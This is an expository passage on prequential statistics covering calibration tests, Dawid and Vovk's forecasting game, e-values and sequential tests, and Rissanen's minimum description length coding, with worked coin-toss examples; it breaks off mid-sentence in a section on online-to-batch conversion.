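Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can recover a guarantee of calibration on any sequence by drawing each forecast at random from a suitable distribution, provided the outcome cannot depend on the draw. But *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that this guarantee fails if the checker may use every efficiently computable selection rule.

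The guarantee also makes calibration a poor sign of expertise, because someone who knows nothing about the weather can achieve it. Foster and Hart therefore recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, in *Calibeating* (2023). It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. On the alternating sequence, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement, while a forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0 for both.

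### Two tests for a finite record

The first test applies to yes-or-no outcomes:

1. For each event, record the forecast p and the outcome x, which is 1 or 0.
2. Add up the differences x − p.
3. Add up p(1 − p), the variance of each outcome according to its forecast.
4. Divide the first sum by the square root of the second to get Z.
5. Compare Z with the standard normal distribution, which lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

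On the ten coin tosses, the forecasts of Laplace's rule add up to 6.85 heads, against 8 observed. The variances add up to 2.09, so Z = 1.15/1.45 = 0.79, which is unremarkable. The fair-coin model gets Z = 3/1.58 = 1.90. For this value, the normal approximation gives a two-sided significance level of 0.058, but the exact level is 0.109, so ten tosses are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

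The checker can also apply the test to selected events. On 100 alternating tosses that begin with a head, the fair-coin model has Z = 0 overall. On the 50 tosses that follow a head, Z is −25/3.54, or −7.07.

The normal distribution applies because, if the forecasts are right, each difference has expected value zero given the past, and a version of the central limit theorem covers sums of such differences. The approximation can still fail if Z is calculated after a fixed number of days. Suppose a forecaster rightly gives a 50% chance of rain every day for a long period. If it rains on more than half of those days, an equally long drought follows, with forecasts of 0%, and Z stays positive. Otherwise the forecasts rightly stay at 50% for the second period, and Z may still become positive. At the end of the second period, Z is therefore positive about 62% of the time, rather than half the time,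 although every forecast was right. Dawid and Vovk avoid the problem by choosing a total for p(1 − p) in advance and calculating Z when the record first reaches it.

The second test is for continuous outcomes, such as temperatures, where each forecast is a whole distribution:

1. For each outcome, find the probability u that the forecast gave to a value no larger than the observed one.
2. Check whether the u values look like independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

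If a forecast is right, the outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution 10% of the time, so u is below 0.1 with probability 0.1. The same is true for any other fraction. This holds whatever happened earlier, so the u values are independent as well as uniform. The result is exact for a record of any length.

Departures from uniformity show what is wrong with the forecasts. On the faulty scale described earlier, readings vary around 109 grams with a standard deviation of 8. A forecaster who centred her forecasts correctly but gave them a standard deviation of 10 would find only 5.5% of the u values in the lowest tenth and 5.5% in the highest. If the u values are uniform but high ones tend to follow high ones, the forecasts fail to account for dependence between successive outcomes. The transform does not work for coin tosses, because a forecast that puts positive probability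 on single outcomes cannot give uniform values.

The test also removes the difference in significance levels between the halving and constant forecasters on the run of 4s. Both have a first u value of 0.9997 and later values of 0.977, so the test rejects them equally strongly. The probability that ten independent uniform values would all exceed 0.97 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Dawid and Vovk's strong prequential principle generalizes this agreement. The weak principle limits what an assessment may use. The strong principle also requires the probabilities attached to the assessment, such as its significance level, to hold for every joint distribution that could have produced the issued forecasts, at least in long records. The hypothesis under test, which Dawid and Vovk describe as collusion, is that a player called Nature looks at each forecast and draws the outcome from it. Under this hypothesis,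 Z is approximately normal and the u values are uniform, whatever strategy the forecaster uses. An analyst can therefore test a weather forecaster who follows no stated rule.

### A game between a forecaster and a sceptic

To explain why so many tests obey the strong principle, Dawid and Vovk replaced the probability distribution with a game. In each round the forecaster announces a probability of rain, p, and offers tickets at £p that pay £1 if it rains. A sceptic buys any number h of them, or sells if h is negative. Once the weather is known, the sceptic's capital changes by h(x − p), where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The sceptic starts with £1 and must never risk going into debt.

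Every ticket is fairly priced under the forecaster's own probabilities, so the sceptic should not be able to get rich. His capital measures the evidence against the forecasts, and no one has to assume that the weather follows any distribution.

Calibration can be restated in terms of how much the sceptic can win. If he always buys tickets numbering 5% of his capital, each round multiplies his capital by 1 + 0.05(x − p). If it rains 10 percentage points more often than forecast on average, £1 grows to at least e^2.5, or £12, after 1,000 days and £148 after 2,000, because ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² for small t.

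When the excess is smaller, the sceptic must bet a smaller fraction of his money. He can divide his £1 among many accounts that bet ever smaller fractions, some on rain and some against it. The forecasts are calibrated in the long run if the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast shrinks to zero. If it doesn't, at least one account grows without limit, and so does the sceptic's total wealth.

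In a 2009 article also called *Prequential Probability*, Vovk uses the game to define probability. An event's upper game-theoretic probability is the smallest starting capital with which a sceptic who never risks debt can reach £1 whenever the event happens. Its upper measure-theoretic probability is the highest probability that any forecasting system gives it. Vovk proved that for yes-or-no outcomes the two are equal, except for events too irregular to matter in practice.

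No forecasting system can give a probability above 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 to the event that, on each of the first three days, the forecast chance of rain is at most 50% and it rains. If this happens, a sceptic who starts with £1/8 and stakes everything on rain at the forecast odds at least doubles his money each day, so he ends with at least £1.

For events that depend on a fixed number of days, the proof works backwards from the last day. At each earlier point it calculates the capital the sceptic needs against the worst possible forecast. These worst-case forecasts form a forecasting system that gives the event a probability exactly equal to the capital the sceptic needs at the start. Vovk interprets the theorem as an equivalence between the prequential view, which uses only the forecasts issued, and the Bayesian view, which derives them from a joint distribution.

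In this game, the forecaster can also get around Oakes's objection without randomizing. Suppose the sceptic must declare, before hearing the forecast, how many tickets he would buy at every possible price, and that the number varies continuously with the price. If he would buy none at some price, the forecaster announces that price. If he would buy at every price, she announces 100%, and tickets that cost £1 cannot make a profit. If he would sell at every price, she announces 0%. In all three cases, his capital does not grow. To exploit Dawid's spoiling sequence, he would have to buy just below 50% and sell at 50%, but continuity rules out that jump. Vovk credits the theorem to Akimichi Takemura and calls the method defensive forecasting.

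### A lead in log loss is a bettor's wealth

Suppose the sceptic has a forecasting system of his own, which gives rain a probability q when the forecaster gives p. If his capital is S, he can buy S(q − p)/[p(1 − p)] tickets. Rain then takes his capital to S·q/p, and a dry day takes it to S·(1 − q)/(1 − p). In both cases the multiplier is the probability that he gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the forecaster gave to it. After n rounds,

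wealth = likelihood ratio = 2^(forecaster's cumulative loss − sceptic's cumulative loss), with the losses in bits.

Dawid and Vovk note that every betting strategy whose capital stays positive corresponds to some set of rival forecasts. The logarithm of the sceptic's capital, relative to its starting value, therefore equals the rival's lead over the forecaster in cumulative log loss.

In the coin example, the odds come from the fair-coin model, and the bettor uses Laplace's rule to choose his bets. At even odds, a bettor who gives heads a probability of q stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of his wealth on heads.

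| Toss | Result | Fraction staked on heads | Wealth afterwards | Lead in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | heads | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | tails | 1/2 | 0.67 | −0.58 |
| 4 | heads | 1/5 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| 5 | heads | 1/3 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| 6 | heads | 3/7 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| 7 | heads | 1/2 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 8 | tails | 5/9 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | heads | 2/5 | 1.42 | 0.51 |
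| 10 | heads | 5/11 | 2.07 | 1.05 |

The final lead of 1.05 bits corresponds to a wealth of 2.07. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the forecaster is right, a bettor who starts with 1 and never risks debt has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching a wealth of C. To see why, suppose he stops betting as soon as he has C. His expected wealth is still 1 because all his bets were fair. It is also at least C times the probability that he reached C, so that probability is at most 1/C.

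If the forecaster is right, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, a lead of 4.32 bits, is therefore at most 1/20. The lead after the ten tosses is far smaller. If the coin's true bias is 80%, the expected lead of Laplace's rule over the fair coin passes 4.32 bits at toss 22.

The analyst can check the record as often as he likes when using the bound, but not when using Z. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct and the sum of p(1 − p) grows without limit, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that Z will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. An analyst who checks every day and stops as soon as Z is outside ±1.96 is therefore certain to reject that forecaster eventually.

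This freedom weakens the evidence from a single look. For eight heads in ten tosses, the exact significance level against a fair coin is 0.109, while betting by Laplace's rule yields a wealth of 2.07 and a bound of only 0.48. A bettor who had settled on 80% heads before the first toss would have reached 6.87, for a bound of 0.15. Laplace's rule did worse because it had to estimate the bias from the tosses.

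### E-values and sequential tests

Statisticians now call a bettor's wealth an e-value. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running version that keeps this property whenever the analyst stops. *The Price of Peeking* (2026), a paper on electromagnetic leaks from cryptographic devices, traces the idea to Ville's inequality and to Abraham Wald's sequential likelihood-ratio test of 1945. In 2021, Glenn Shafer recast significance testing as a betting game in which the hypothesis represents a bookmaker's beliefs. *Axioms for validity* (2026) makes explicit that the condition on the expected value fits a risk-neutral bookmaker. A bookmaker who feared large losses would refuse some bets that are fair on average.

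Any rival forecasts give a valid test, but some make the bettor's wealth grow faster. If the data follow Q and the forecaster uses P, a bettor who uses R increases the log of his wealth by KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R) per round on average. He does best by betting according to his true beliefs, the rule John Kelly published for gamblers in 1956.

A wrong R reduces growth but does not affect validity, and *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) relies on this. Its test hides a new stretch of data among stretches simulated from the hypothesis, and the bettor spreads a stake of 1 over the positions. The e-value is the number of positions times the stake on the new data's position. With 20 positions, a bettor who stakes everything on one position gets an e-value of 20 if it is the right one, which happens 1 time in 20 if the hypothesis is true. The best strategy divides the stake in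 proportion to the likelihood ratio, but the test remains valid if the bettor only has an estimate of that ratio.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) shows how much the choice of bet matters. A bettor is shown pairs of patients, one on the treatment and one on the control. Before seeing each pair's results, he stakes a fraction λ of his wealth on the treatment doing better. A tie leaves his wealth unchanged. If the treatment and control are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely whatever the success rate, so the test can be run without knowing that rate.

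Suppose the treatment succeeds in 45% of patients and the control in 30%. The treatment then wins 31.5% of the pairs and loses 16.5%. The best λ is about 0.31, and at the average growth rate the wealth reaches 20 after about 126 pairs. With λ = 0.1 it takes about 237 pairs. With λ = 0.6 the wealth tends to shrink, although the treatment works. λ = 0.31 corresponds to a rival forecaster who gives the treatment a 66% chance of winning each untied pair, and λ = 0.6 to one who gives it an 80% chance.

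The same game can also estimate a quantity. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a separate bettor plays against each candidate value of a model's performance. Ideally, a bettor's wealth grows quickly if the value is wrong and stays small if it is right. At any time, the analyst can report the range of values whose bettors still have wealth below 20. The way the evaluator chooses the test questions limits how much a bettor can stake without risking debt, and small stakes slow the growth of wealth. *Betting on Bets* (2026) uses the game to test whether one investment is less likely than another to fall below any given return.

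A hypothesis may also be a whole family of distributions. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes the e-process for a family as the smallest wealth across many simultaneous games on the same data, one against each member. In the family of all coins, the fair coin fits the ten alternating tosses best. The forecaster who gives 90% to the opposite of the last result leads it by 7.63 bits, so his wealth is at least 198 against every coin. Provided he chose this rule before seeing the data, that is strong evidence against the whole family, even though the fair coin has Z = 0 on the same tosses.

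The rival must make genuine one-step forecasts. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves that prequential codes give valid e-processes, while codes that minimize the worst-case regret for a known number of observations in general do not. For coin tosses, a code of the second kind gives each sequence its probability under the best-fitting coin, divided by the total of these probabilities over all sequences of that length. For two tosses the total is 2.5, so a head followed by a tail gets (1/4)/2.5 = 0.1, which is 0.400 times its probability under a fair coin. For three tosses the total is 2.89, and the ratio rises to 0.410 whether the third toss is a head or a tail. A bettor's wealth cannot rise on both outcomes, because no bet at fair odds wins whichever way the coin lands.

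## Predictive coding and the minimum description length principle

Jorma Rissanen, who worked at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, arrived at the cumulative log loss through his work on data compression. His first codes described a model and then the data. Six years later he had a code that omitted the model description.

### Describe the model, then the data

The number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed to have produced it. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. This determines both the real-valued parameters and whole numbers such as how many past observations the model uses. According to Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, Wallace and Boulton had made a similar proposal in 1968 under the name minimum message length, but their method is Bayesian,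 unlike MDL.

The code of 1978 has two parts. The sender first states a distribution q from the family, using ℓ(q) bits, and then codes the data with q. The message has length

ℓ(q) − log q(x₁, …, xₙ).

A richer family can shorten the second part, but its distributions take more bits to state.

Suppose 100 coin tosses alternate between heads and tails. The candidate models are a coin with a fixed chance of heads, a chain in which the chance of heads depends on the previous toss, and a chain in which it depends on the previous two. A crude code that Grünwald describes in his tutorial encodes each parameter as a count between 0 and 100, which takes log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. Each opening toss that has too few tosses before it for the chain to predict it takes one bit.

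| Model | Parameters | Bits for the parameters | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coin | 1 | 6.7 | 100 | 106.7 |
| Depends on the last toss | 2 | 13.3 | 1 | 14.3 |
| Depends on the last two tosses | 4 | 26.6 | 2 | 28.6 |

Both chains predict the alternation perfectly, but the longer one needs two more parameters to do it, so the principle selects the shorter one.

### How precisely to state a parameter

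Sending the exact number of heads in n tosses specifies θ, the probability of heads, more precisely than necessary. Suppose 10,000 tosses contain about 80% heads. A finer grid of possible values for θ takes more bits to index, while a coarser one forces the sender to round θ and code the tosses with a slightly wrong probability. Rounding θ by e adds about n·e²/[2θ(1 − θ)] nats to the expected code length.

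| Spacing of the grid | Bits to state θ | Average bits lost to rounding | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 38 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.004 | 10.0 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.00004 | 13.3 |

The best spacing here is 0.014, with an overhead of 6.9 bits. In general the best spacing is proportional to 1/√n, because the rounding cost depends on n·e². The statistical uncertainty is also proportional to 1/√n. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the share of heads in 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.004, so it is hard to tell apart coins whose probabilities of heads differ by much less than that.

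Stating k parameters, each to a precision of 1/√n, takes (k/2) log n bits plus a constant. The crude count code uses a precision of 1/n, which takes twice as many bits. Roos points out that the leading terms match the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz also published in 1978.

### A code without a preamble

In 1984 Rissanen compared two kinds of code. A nonadaptive code estimates the parameters from the whole sequence and sends them as a preamble, so the sender must have all the data before starting. An adaptive code re-estimates the parameters at each step from the observations already sent and uses that estimate to code the next one. It needs no preamble because the receiver can apply the same rule. The adaptive code uses the plug-in forecaster described earlier, and its message length is the prequential code length.

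Rissanen found it perplexing that adaptive codes, which never encode the parameters, have the same (k/2) log n of extra length as codes that do. In an adaptive code, the extra length comes from early forecasts, which rest on poor estimates. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, show that after i observations, using an efficient estimate of k parameters instead of their true values adds about k/(2i) nats to the code length of the next observation. The sum of 1/i up to n is about ln n, so the total is about (k/2) ln n nats.

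For bell curves of known width and unknown centre, the sum can be worked out exactly. Start with the second reading, and compare each forecaster with one who knows the centre. A plug-in forecaster who uses the mean of i readings has an expected excess of 1/(2i) nats. A Bayes mixture with a flat prior uses a wider curve, and its expected excess is

½ ln(1 + 1/i) = ½ [ln(i + 1) − ln i].

The intermediate terms in the sum over i = 1, …, n − 1 cancel, leaving exactly ½ ln n. For 1,000 readings that is 4.98 bits, compared with 5.40 for the plug-in forecaster. The gap never exceeds 0.42 bits. Each tenfold increase in the data adds about 1.66 bits for each forecaster, however large the sample already is.

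Rissanen also extended the result to squared error. For a time series in which each value depends linearly on the previous p values plus noise of variance σ², the expected squared error after t observations is about σ²(1 + p/t), as Davisson had found in 1965. The average over n forecasts is about σ²(1 + p ln n/n). With two coefficients and 1,000 observations, having to learn the coefficients increases the average squared error by 1.4% of the noise variance. At that time Rissanen could construct optimal adaptive codes only for such autoregressive series and for Markov chains, but he conjectured that they existed more widely.

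### How Rissanen's work relates to Dawid's

Dawid and Rissanen both published in 1984, and they seem to have independently reached the same construction, which makes one-step forecasts with re-estimated parameters and sums their log losses. Rissanen submitted his paper in July 1983, and its references include nothing by Dawid. He wanted short codes and a sound way to estimate the number of parameters. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, observe that Dawid's motive was to test the validity of statistical models, not prediction for its own sake. Dawid's calibration tests have no counterpart in Rissanen's 1984 paper.

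By 1998, Rissanen and his co-authors were describing predictive coding as having "an intimate connection with the prequential approach". Grünwald (2007) devotes a section of *The Minimum Description Length Principle* to the relationship. Grünwald and Roos credit both Rissanen and Dawid with the insight that choosing the model with the shortest code length amounts to choosing the one with the best record of prediction.

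### Rissanen's lower bound

The cost of (k/2) log n might have been a weakness of these particular codes. Rissanen proved in 1984 that, up to a vanishing fraction, no code can avoid it. The theorem has these conditions:

- The family has k parameters, which range over a closed and bounded region with a non-empty interior.
- The data come from a member of the family, with parameter value θ.
- The maximum-likelihood estimate obeys the central limit theorem: at every interior point its error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution.

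Let Hₙ(θ) be the entropy of a sequence of n observations, which is the expected code length for someone who knows θ. Then for any code whatever, and any ε > 0,

expected code length ≥ Hₙ(θ) + (1 − ε)(k/2) log n

for every θ outside an exceptional set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. If the family is also smooth enough, there are codes that reach this bound for every θ. A forecasting system with log loss corresponds to a code, so the bound also limits how cheaply any forecaster can learn k parameters.

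The theorem needs an exceptional set because a code can be tuned to particular parameter values. For example, a mixture of nine coins with heads-probabilities 0.1 to 0.9 is never more than 3.17 bits worse than the best of the nine, for any n. If the true heads-probability is 0.85, the nearest coin in the mixture loses 0.012 bits per toss relative to the true coin, or about 121 bits over 10,000 tosses, while the theorem's bound is 6.64 bits. The nine values have zero volume, so the mixture does not contradict the theorem.

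The proof uses the precision argument in reverse. For 10,000 tosses, the biases from 0.1 to 0.9 can be divided into 40 intervals of width 0.02. If the coin's true bias is at the centre of an interval, the observed share of heads falls in that interval at least 95% of the time. Each interval therefore has its own set of typical sequences, and the 40 sets do not overlap.

A code assigns probabilities to sequences that add up to at most 1, so at least one of these sets gets no more than 1/40. A coin at the centre of that set's interval produces sequences from the set 95% of the time, so the expected excess for that coin is at least 4.7 bits. A code can favour some intervals at the expense of others, but at most four can receive a quarter of the probability each. As the sample size n increases, the intervals become narrower and their number grows in proportion to √n for one parameter and n^(k/2)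 for k parameters. The typical excess therefore grows as (k/2) log n, and the favoured intervals cover a shrinking share of the region.

Later work strengthened the theorem. In *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, Rissanen (1986) derived a bound on prediction errors from a bound on code length. Roos credits that paper with reducing the exceptions to a set of volume zero. Barron and colleagues also give a version for individual sequences, in which, for almost every θ and almost every sequence θ generates, no forecasting system's regret falls more than a bounded amount below (k/2) log n.

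The theorem assumes that k stays fixed as n grows, so it gives no usable figure for a model with more parameters than observations. The code length for a large neural network therefore need not include ½ log n for each weight.

### The guarantee from prior weight

Rissanen's bound is a lower bound that applies to every forecaster. The prior-weight guarantee described earlier gives an upper bound for Bayes mixtures, whose cumulative loss exceeds that of any model in the mixture by at most log(1/w), where w is the model's prior weight. For 1,000 equally weighted models, this is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits in total, regardless of the number of observations. That is about 0.01 bits per observation over 1,000 observations and 0.00001 over a million. The guarantee holds for every sequence, even if the data are not i.i.d. and every model in the mixture is wrong.

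The list of models may also be infinite. With weights 1/(j(j + 1)), which add up to 1, the first model has a penalty of 1 bit and the thousandth has a penalty of 19.9 bits. The penalty grows without limit down the list, so the mixture needs more data before its average loss comes close to that of a model far down the list.

A two-part code over the same list names one model and then encodes the data with it. Its length is the smallest value of −log p + log(1/w) over the list, where p is the probability the model gives the data and w is the model's weight in the mixture. The mixture code is never longer, because it gives the data a probability equal to the sum of all the products w·p, which is at least as large as the largest of them. If all 1,000 models give the data the same probability, the mixture has no regret, while the two-part code still uses 9.97 bits to name one of them.

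The difference becomes much larger when the two-part code makes one-step forecasts. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that these forecasts converge to the right ones if the true distribution is on the list, but that the bounds on their total loss are exponentially worse than those for a mixture. The following example is similar to theirs.

A coin always lands heads, and a forecaster has 1,000 equally weighted models of it. One predicts heads forever. The other 999 predict heads until they switch permanently to tails, with one model switching at each toss from 1 to 999. Before each of these tosses, the forecaster compares the shortest two-part description of the record followed by heads with that of the record followed by tails. Some surviving model fits each continuation perfectly, so both descriptions take 9.97 bits and the forecast is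 50%. The forecaster loses one bit per toss, or 999 bits in all. A mixture of the models weights the surviving ones equally, and only one of them predicts tails next. The probability it gives tails therefore rises from 1/1,000 on the first toss to 1/2 on the last, when two models are left. Its total loss over the 999 tosses is 9.97 bits.

The two-part code also describes the finished record in only 9.97 bits, but its code lengths do not come from a single probability distribution over growing sequences. The record followed by heads and the record followed by tails each get probability 1/1,000, which adds up to twice the probability of the record itself. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives heads and tails 1/2 each, so the resulting forecast has a log loss of one bit at every step.

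For a continuous parameter, the prior gives positive weight to a neighbourhood of values but not to any single value. In the earlier example of 10,000 tosses with 80% heads, a uniform prior on the bias gives the coins between 0.795 and 0.805 a combined weight of 0.01, which adds 6.64 bits to the bound on the mixture's regret. Their code lengths are on average only 0.38 bits longer than the best coin's, so the regret is at most 7.0 bits, the same as the overhead of the two-part code with a spacing of 0.01. The actual regret is 6.64 bits.

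### Four universal codes

Rissanen's theory uses the two-part code, the Bayes mixture, the plug-in forecaster and normalized maximum likelihood (NML). NML is the code from the previous section that minimizes worst-case regret for a known number of observations. The table compares these codes for a regular family with k parameters, such as coins or bell curves.

| Code | Construction | Regret | Needs n in advance? |
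|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | State a parameter value from a grid, then code the data with it | (k/2) log n plus a constant, with a well-chosen grid | Yes, to set the grid's spacing |
| Bayes mixture | Average the family's probabilities with a prior | (k/2) log n plus a constant, unless the best fit approaches the edge of the family | No |
| NML | Rescale the best-fit probabilities so that they add up to 1 | The same on every sequence, where the sum is finite; it grows as (k/2) log n | Yes |
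| Prequential plug-in | Forecast each observation with an estimate from the earlier ones | (k/2) log n plus a constant, on average over data from the family | No |

The constants matter for short sequences. For ten tosses, the two-part code below uses three coins, with biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The plug-in forecaster adds half a head and half a tail to the counts. Grünwald and Roos note that for coins this rule gives the same predictions as a Bayes mixture under Jeffreys' prior, which gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1.

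| Regret in bits after ten tosses | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, three coins | 1.58 | 1.58 | 4.80 |
| Bayes mixture, uniform prior (Laplace's rule) | 1.44 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Plug-in, adding half | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| NML | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

NML is the worst of the four on the first two sequences and the best on the last. Its regret is always log₂ 4.66 = 2.22 bits, where 4.66 is the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all the sequences. No code has a smaller worst-case regret. Yuri Shtarkov published this result in 1987. Any other distribution gives some sequence less probability than NML does, because NML's probabilities add up to 1 and no distribution's can add up to more. On that sequence, the other distribution's regret is above 2.22 bits.

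By 10,000 tosses, the differences are small compared with the total, at least in the interior of the family. With 8,000 heads, the regret is 6.6 bits for Laplace's rule and 7.0 for both NML and the half-count rule. The edge effect in the table appears when all 10,000 tosses are heads. The regret is then 7.0 bits for NML and 7.5 for the half-count rule, but 13.3 for Laplace's rule, because a uniform prior puts little weight near a bias of 1.

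NML's guarantee requires knowing the length of the sequence in advance, so a forecaster who does not know when the data will stop cannot use it. After a first toss of heads, NML gives heads a probability of 80% on the second toss if there will be two tosses in total, and 79.5% if there will be three. As the total grows, the probability approaches 75%, which is the half-count rule's forecast. Grünwald's book has a section on why, of the first three codes, only the Bayes mixture is prequential.

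NML also fails for some simple families, such as bell curves with a known width and a centre that could be anywhere, because the best-fit probabilities of all possible data add up to infinity. Grünwald and Roos describe a remedy called the luckiness function, which weights each best fit so that the sum is finite. The analyst then has small regret if the data fall where the weight is high. Unlike prior probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1, and a high weight need not express a belief that the parameter is there. One option is to set aside the first few observations and use them to choose the weights.

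Rissanen regarded NML as the ideal and the other codes as approximations for when it is too hard to compute. The plug-in code is the easiest to use because it requires only an estimator. For this reason, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces prequential coding as the more tractable one-part code. It also points out that the regret of a two-part code is an upper limit on the length of the model's description, since the rest of the regret comes from the model not fitting the data perfectly. No part of a prequential message describes the model, so the regret measures the extra code length due to learning without splitting it into these two parts.

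The plug-in code has the weakest guarantee of the four. Its regret of (k/2) log n holds only on average, and the growth rate can change when the model is misspecified.

### Prequential efficiency

Dawid's counterpart to an optimal code is a prequentially efficient forecasting system. In Dawid's definition, a system P is efficient for a family if, for every rival system Q,

L(n) of P − L(n) of Q stays bounded above as n grows,

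with probability 1 under the distribution with parameter θ, for almost all θ. "Almost all" allows exceptions with zero total volume. A rival may lead by a fixed number of bits but cannot pull away forever, except at those values. The losses of any two efficient systems therefore differ by a bounded amount.

The betting argument from the previous section shows why a Bayes mixture is efficient if its prior density is positive everywhere. Suppose the data come from the mixture. A bettor who uses Q against the mixture's odds then makes only fair bets, so with probability 1 his wealth stays bounded. Q's lead is the log of his wealth, so it is bounded above. The mixture is an average over θ, and an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if almost all of them do. The lead is therefore bounded above with probability 1 for almost every θ.

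Barron and colleagues quantify this argument. If θ is drawn from the prior, the chance that a given rival's code length is ever more than 10 bits shorter than the mixture's is at most 1/1,024. So for every θ outside a set with prior probability at most 1/32, that chance is at most 1/32.

A plug-in system is efficient if its estimator is efficient, meaning that the estimator has the smallest variance generally attainable in large samples. For bell curves the mean qualifies, and the plug-in system's cumulative loss stays within a bounded distance of the mixture's. The median is not efficient, because its large-sample variance is about 57% greater. A forecaster who uses the median also converges to the right forecasts, so she is prequentially consistent, but her cumulative excess loss is about 57% larger. Each time the data increase tenfold, she falls nearly one bit further behind a forecaster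 who uses the mean. Skouras and Dawid (1999), in *On efficient probability forecasting systems*, concentrate on plug-in systems and study their use for checking and selecting models. Their earlier paper, *On efficient point prediction systems* (1998), defines efficiency for single-number predictions by the long-run sum of squared errors and does not require independent observations.

The Bayes mixture is efficient and attains Rissanen's bound to leading order. Its regret is (k/2) log n plus a bounded term, so every efficient system has the same leading regret term for almost all θ. In both theories, a rival can do better only at special parameter values. For example, a forecaster who assumes a coin has bias 0.8 leads every efficient system by about ½ log n bits if that is correct, and falls behind them without limit if the bias is anything else.

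Rissanen's statement is about the average code length at each n and allows a gap of ε log n, which can grow without limit. Dawid's is about the running totals along a single infinite sequence and allows only a bounded gap. Because that bound can depend on the sequence, Dawid's statement does not provide a numerical limit on the gap at any particular n.

### What coding adds to prediction

Coding provides a common unit for things that do not look like predictions, such as the choice of variables in a regression. A statistician with 20 candidate variables can code her choice by stating how many she uses and then which ones. In the scheme that Grünwald and Roos describe, a choice of three variables takes log₂ 21 + log₂ 1,140 = 14.5 bits, and a choice of ten takes 21.9. To be selected, the larger model must therefore compress the data by 7.3 bits more than the smaller one. A Bayesian could reach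 the same result with prior weights, but would have to defend them as beliefs. In MDL the weights express only the hope that a few variables will be enough.

Coding also gives a reason to choose log loss, because it is the loss that equals a code length. The counting argument behind Rissanen's bound relies on Kraft's inequality, which all code lengths must satisfy.

The prequential code length and the cumulative log loss are the same number, so compressing the data provides no evidence about a forecaster beyond its losses. Grünwald and Roos wrote their introduction to MDL so that readers can follow it without knowing about data compression. The analyst still has to choose a family of models to search, because no mechanical procedure can find the best model among all computable ones, a result that Barron and colleagues cite from the theory of algorithmic complexity.

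The coding view still uses the idea of a true distribution. Rissanen, like Dawid, rejected the aim of estimating one, and a code length is defined for a particular data set whether or not one exists. But his lower bound assumes that the data come from a member of the model family, and Roos acknowledges that the theory often assumes a true distribution for the sake of argument.

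## Why cumulative loss bounds expected held-out loss on i.i.d. data

Cumulative loss measures a forecaster's performance on past data. When the data are i.i.d., it also bounds the expected loss on new data, under conditions that depend on which forecaster the analyst uses on that data.

### Every loss is a test on new data

The forecaster fᵢ is trained on the first i observations, so its forecast of observation i + 1 depends only on them. With i.i.d. data, observation i + 1 is independent of the first i and has the same distribution as any future observation. Given the first i observations, the expected loss of fᵢ on observation i + 1 therefore equals its expected loss on new data. Averaging over all possible first i observations gives the expected held-out loss R(i).

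Expected values add up even when the quantities depend on one another, as successive losses do. So

E[L(n)] = R(0) + R(1) + … + R(n − 1),

and L(n)/n is an unbiased estimate of the average height of the learning curve over its first n points. The identity holds for any loss and any forecasting system, and it does not require any model to be true.

For Laplace's rule and ten tosses of the 80% coin, this average height is the 0.834 bits per toss given earlier. The total loss varies across possible records of ten tosses with a standard deviation of 2.27 bits, so a single record estimates the average height with a standard error of about 0.23 bits per toss.

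### From n forecasters to one

A run produces n forecasters, but a user generally wants one. An online-to-batch conversion turns a bound on the cumulative loss of a run into a bound on the held-out loss of a single predictor. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) describes an early example by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who took a limit on the number of mistakes that the Perceptron, an early learning algorithm, can make and derived a bound on its expected error on new data.

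The simplest conversion is to stop at random, drawing i uniformly from 0, 1, …, n − 1 and keeping fᵢ. Its expected held-out loss is the average of R(0) to R(n − 1), which equals E[L(n)]/n exactly, for any loss. The analyst can draw i before collecting any data and train on only i observations. The drawback is that, on average, fᵢ uses only about half of the sample.

Averaging the forecasts wastes less. For each possible outcome, let the new forecaster f̄ announce the mean of the probabilities that f₀, …, fₙ₋₁ give to it. Log loss is convex: the loss of an average probability is at most the average of the losses. For example, forecasts of 90% and 10% for what happened lose 0.15 and 3.32 bits, with a mean of 1.74, while their average of 50% loses 1 bit. Apply this inequality to a new observation and take expected values, and

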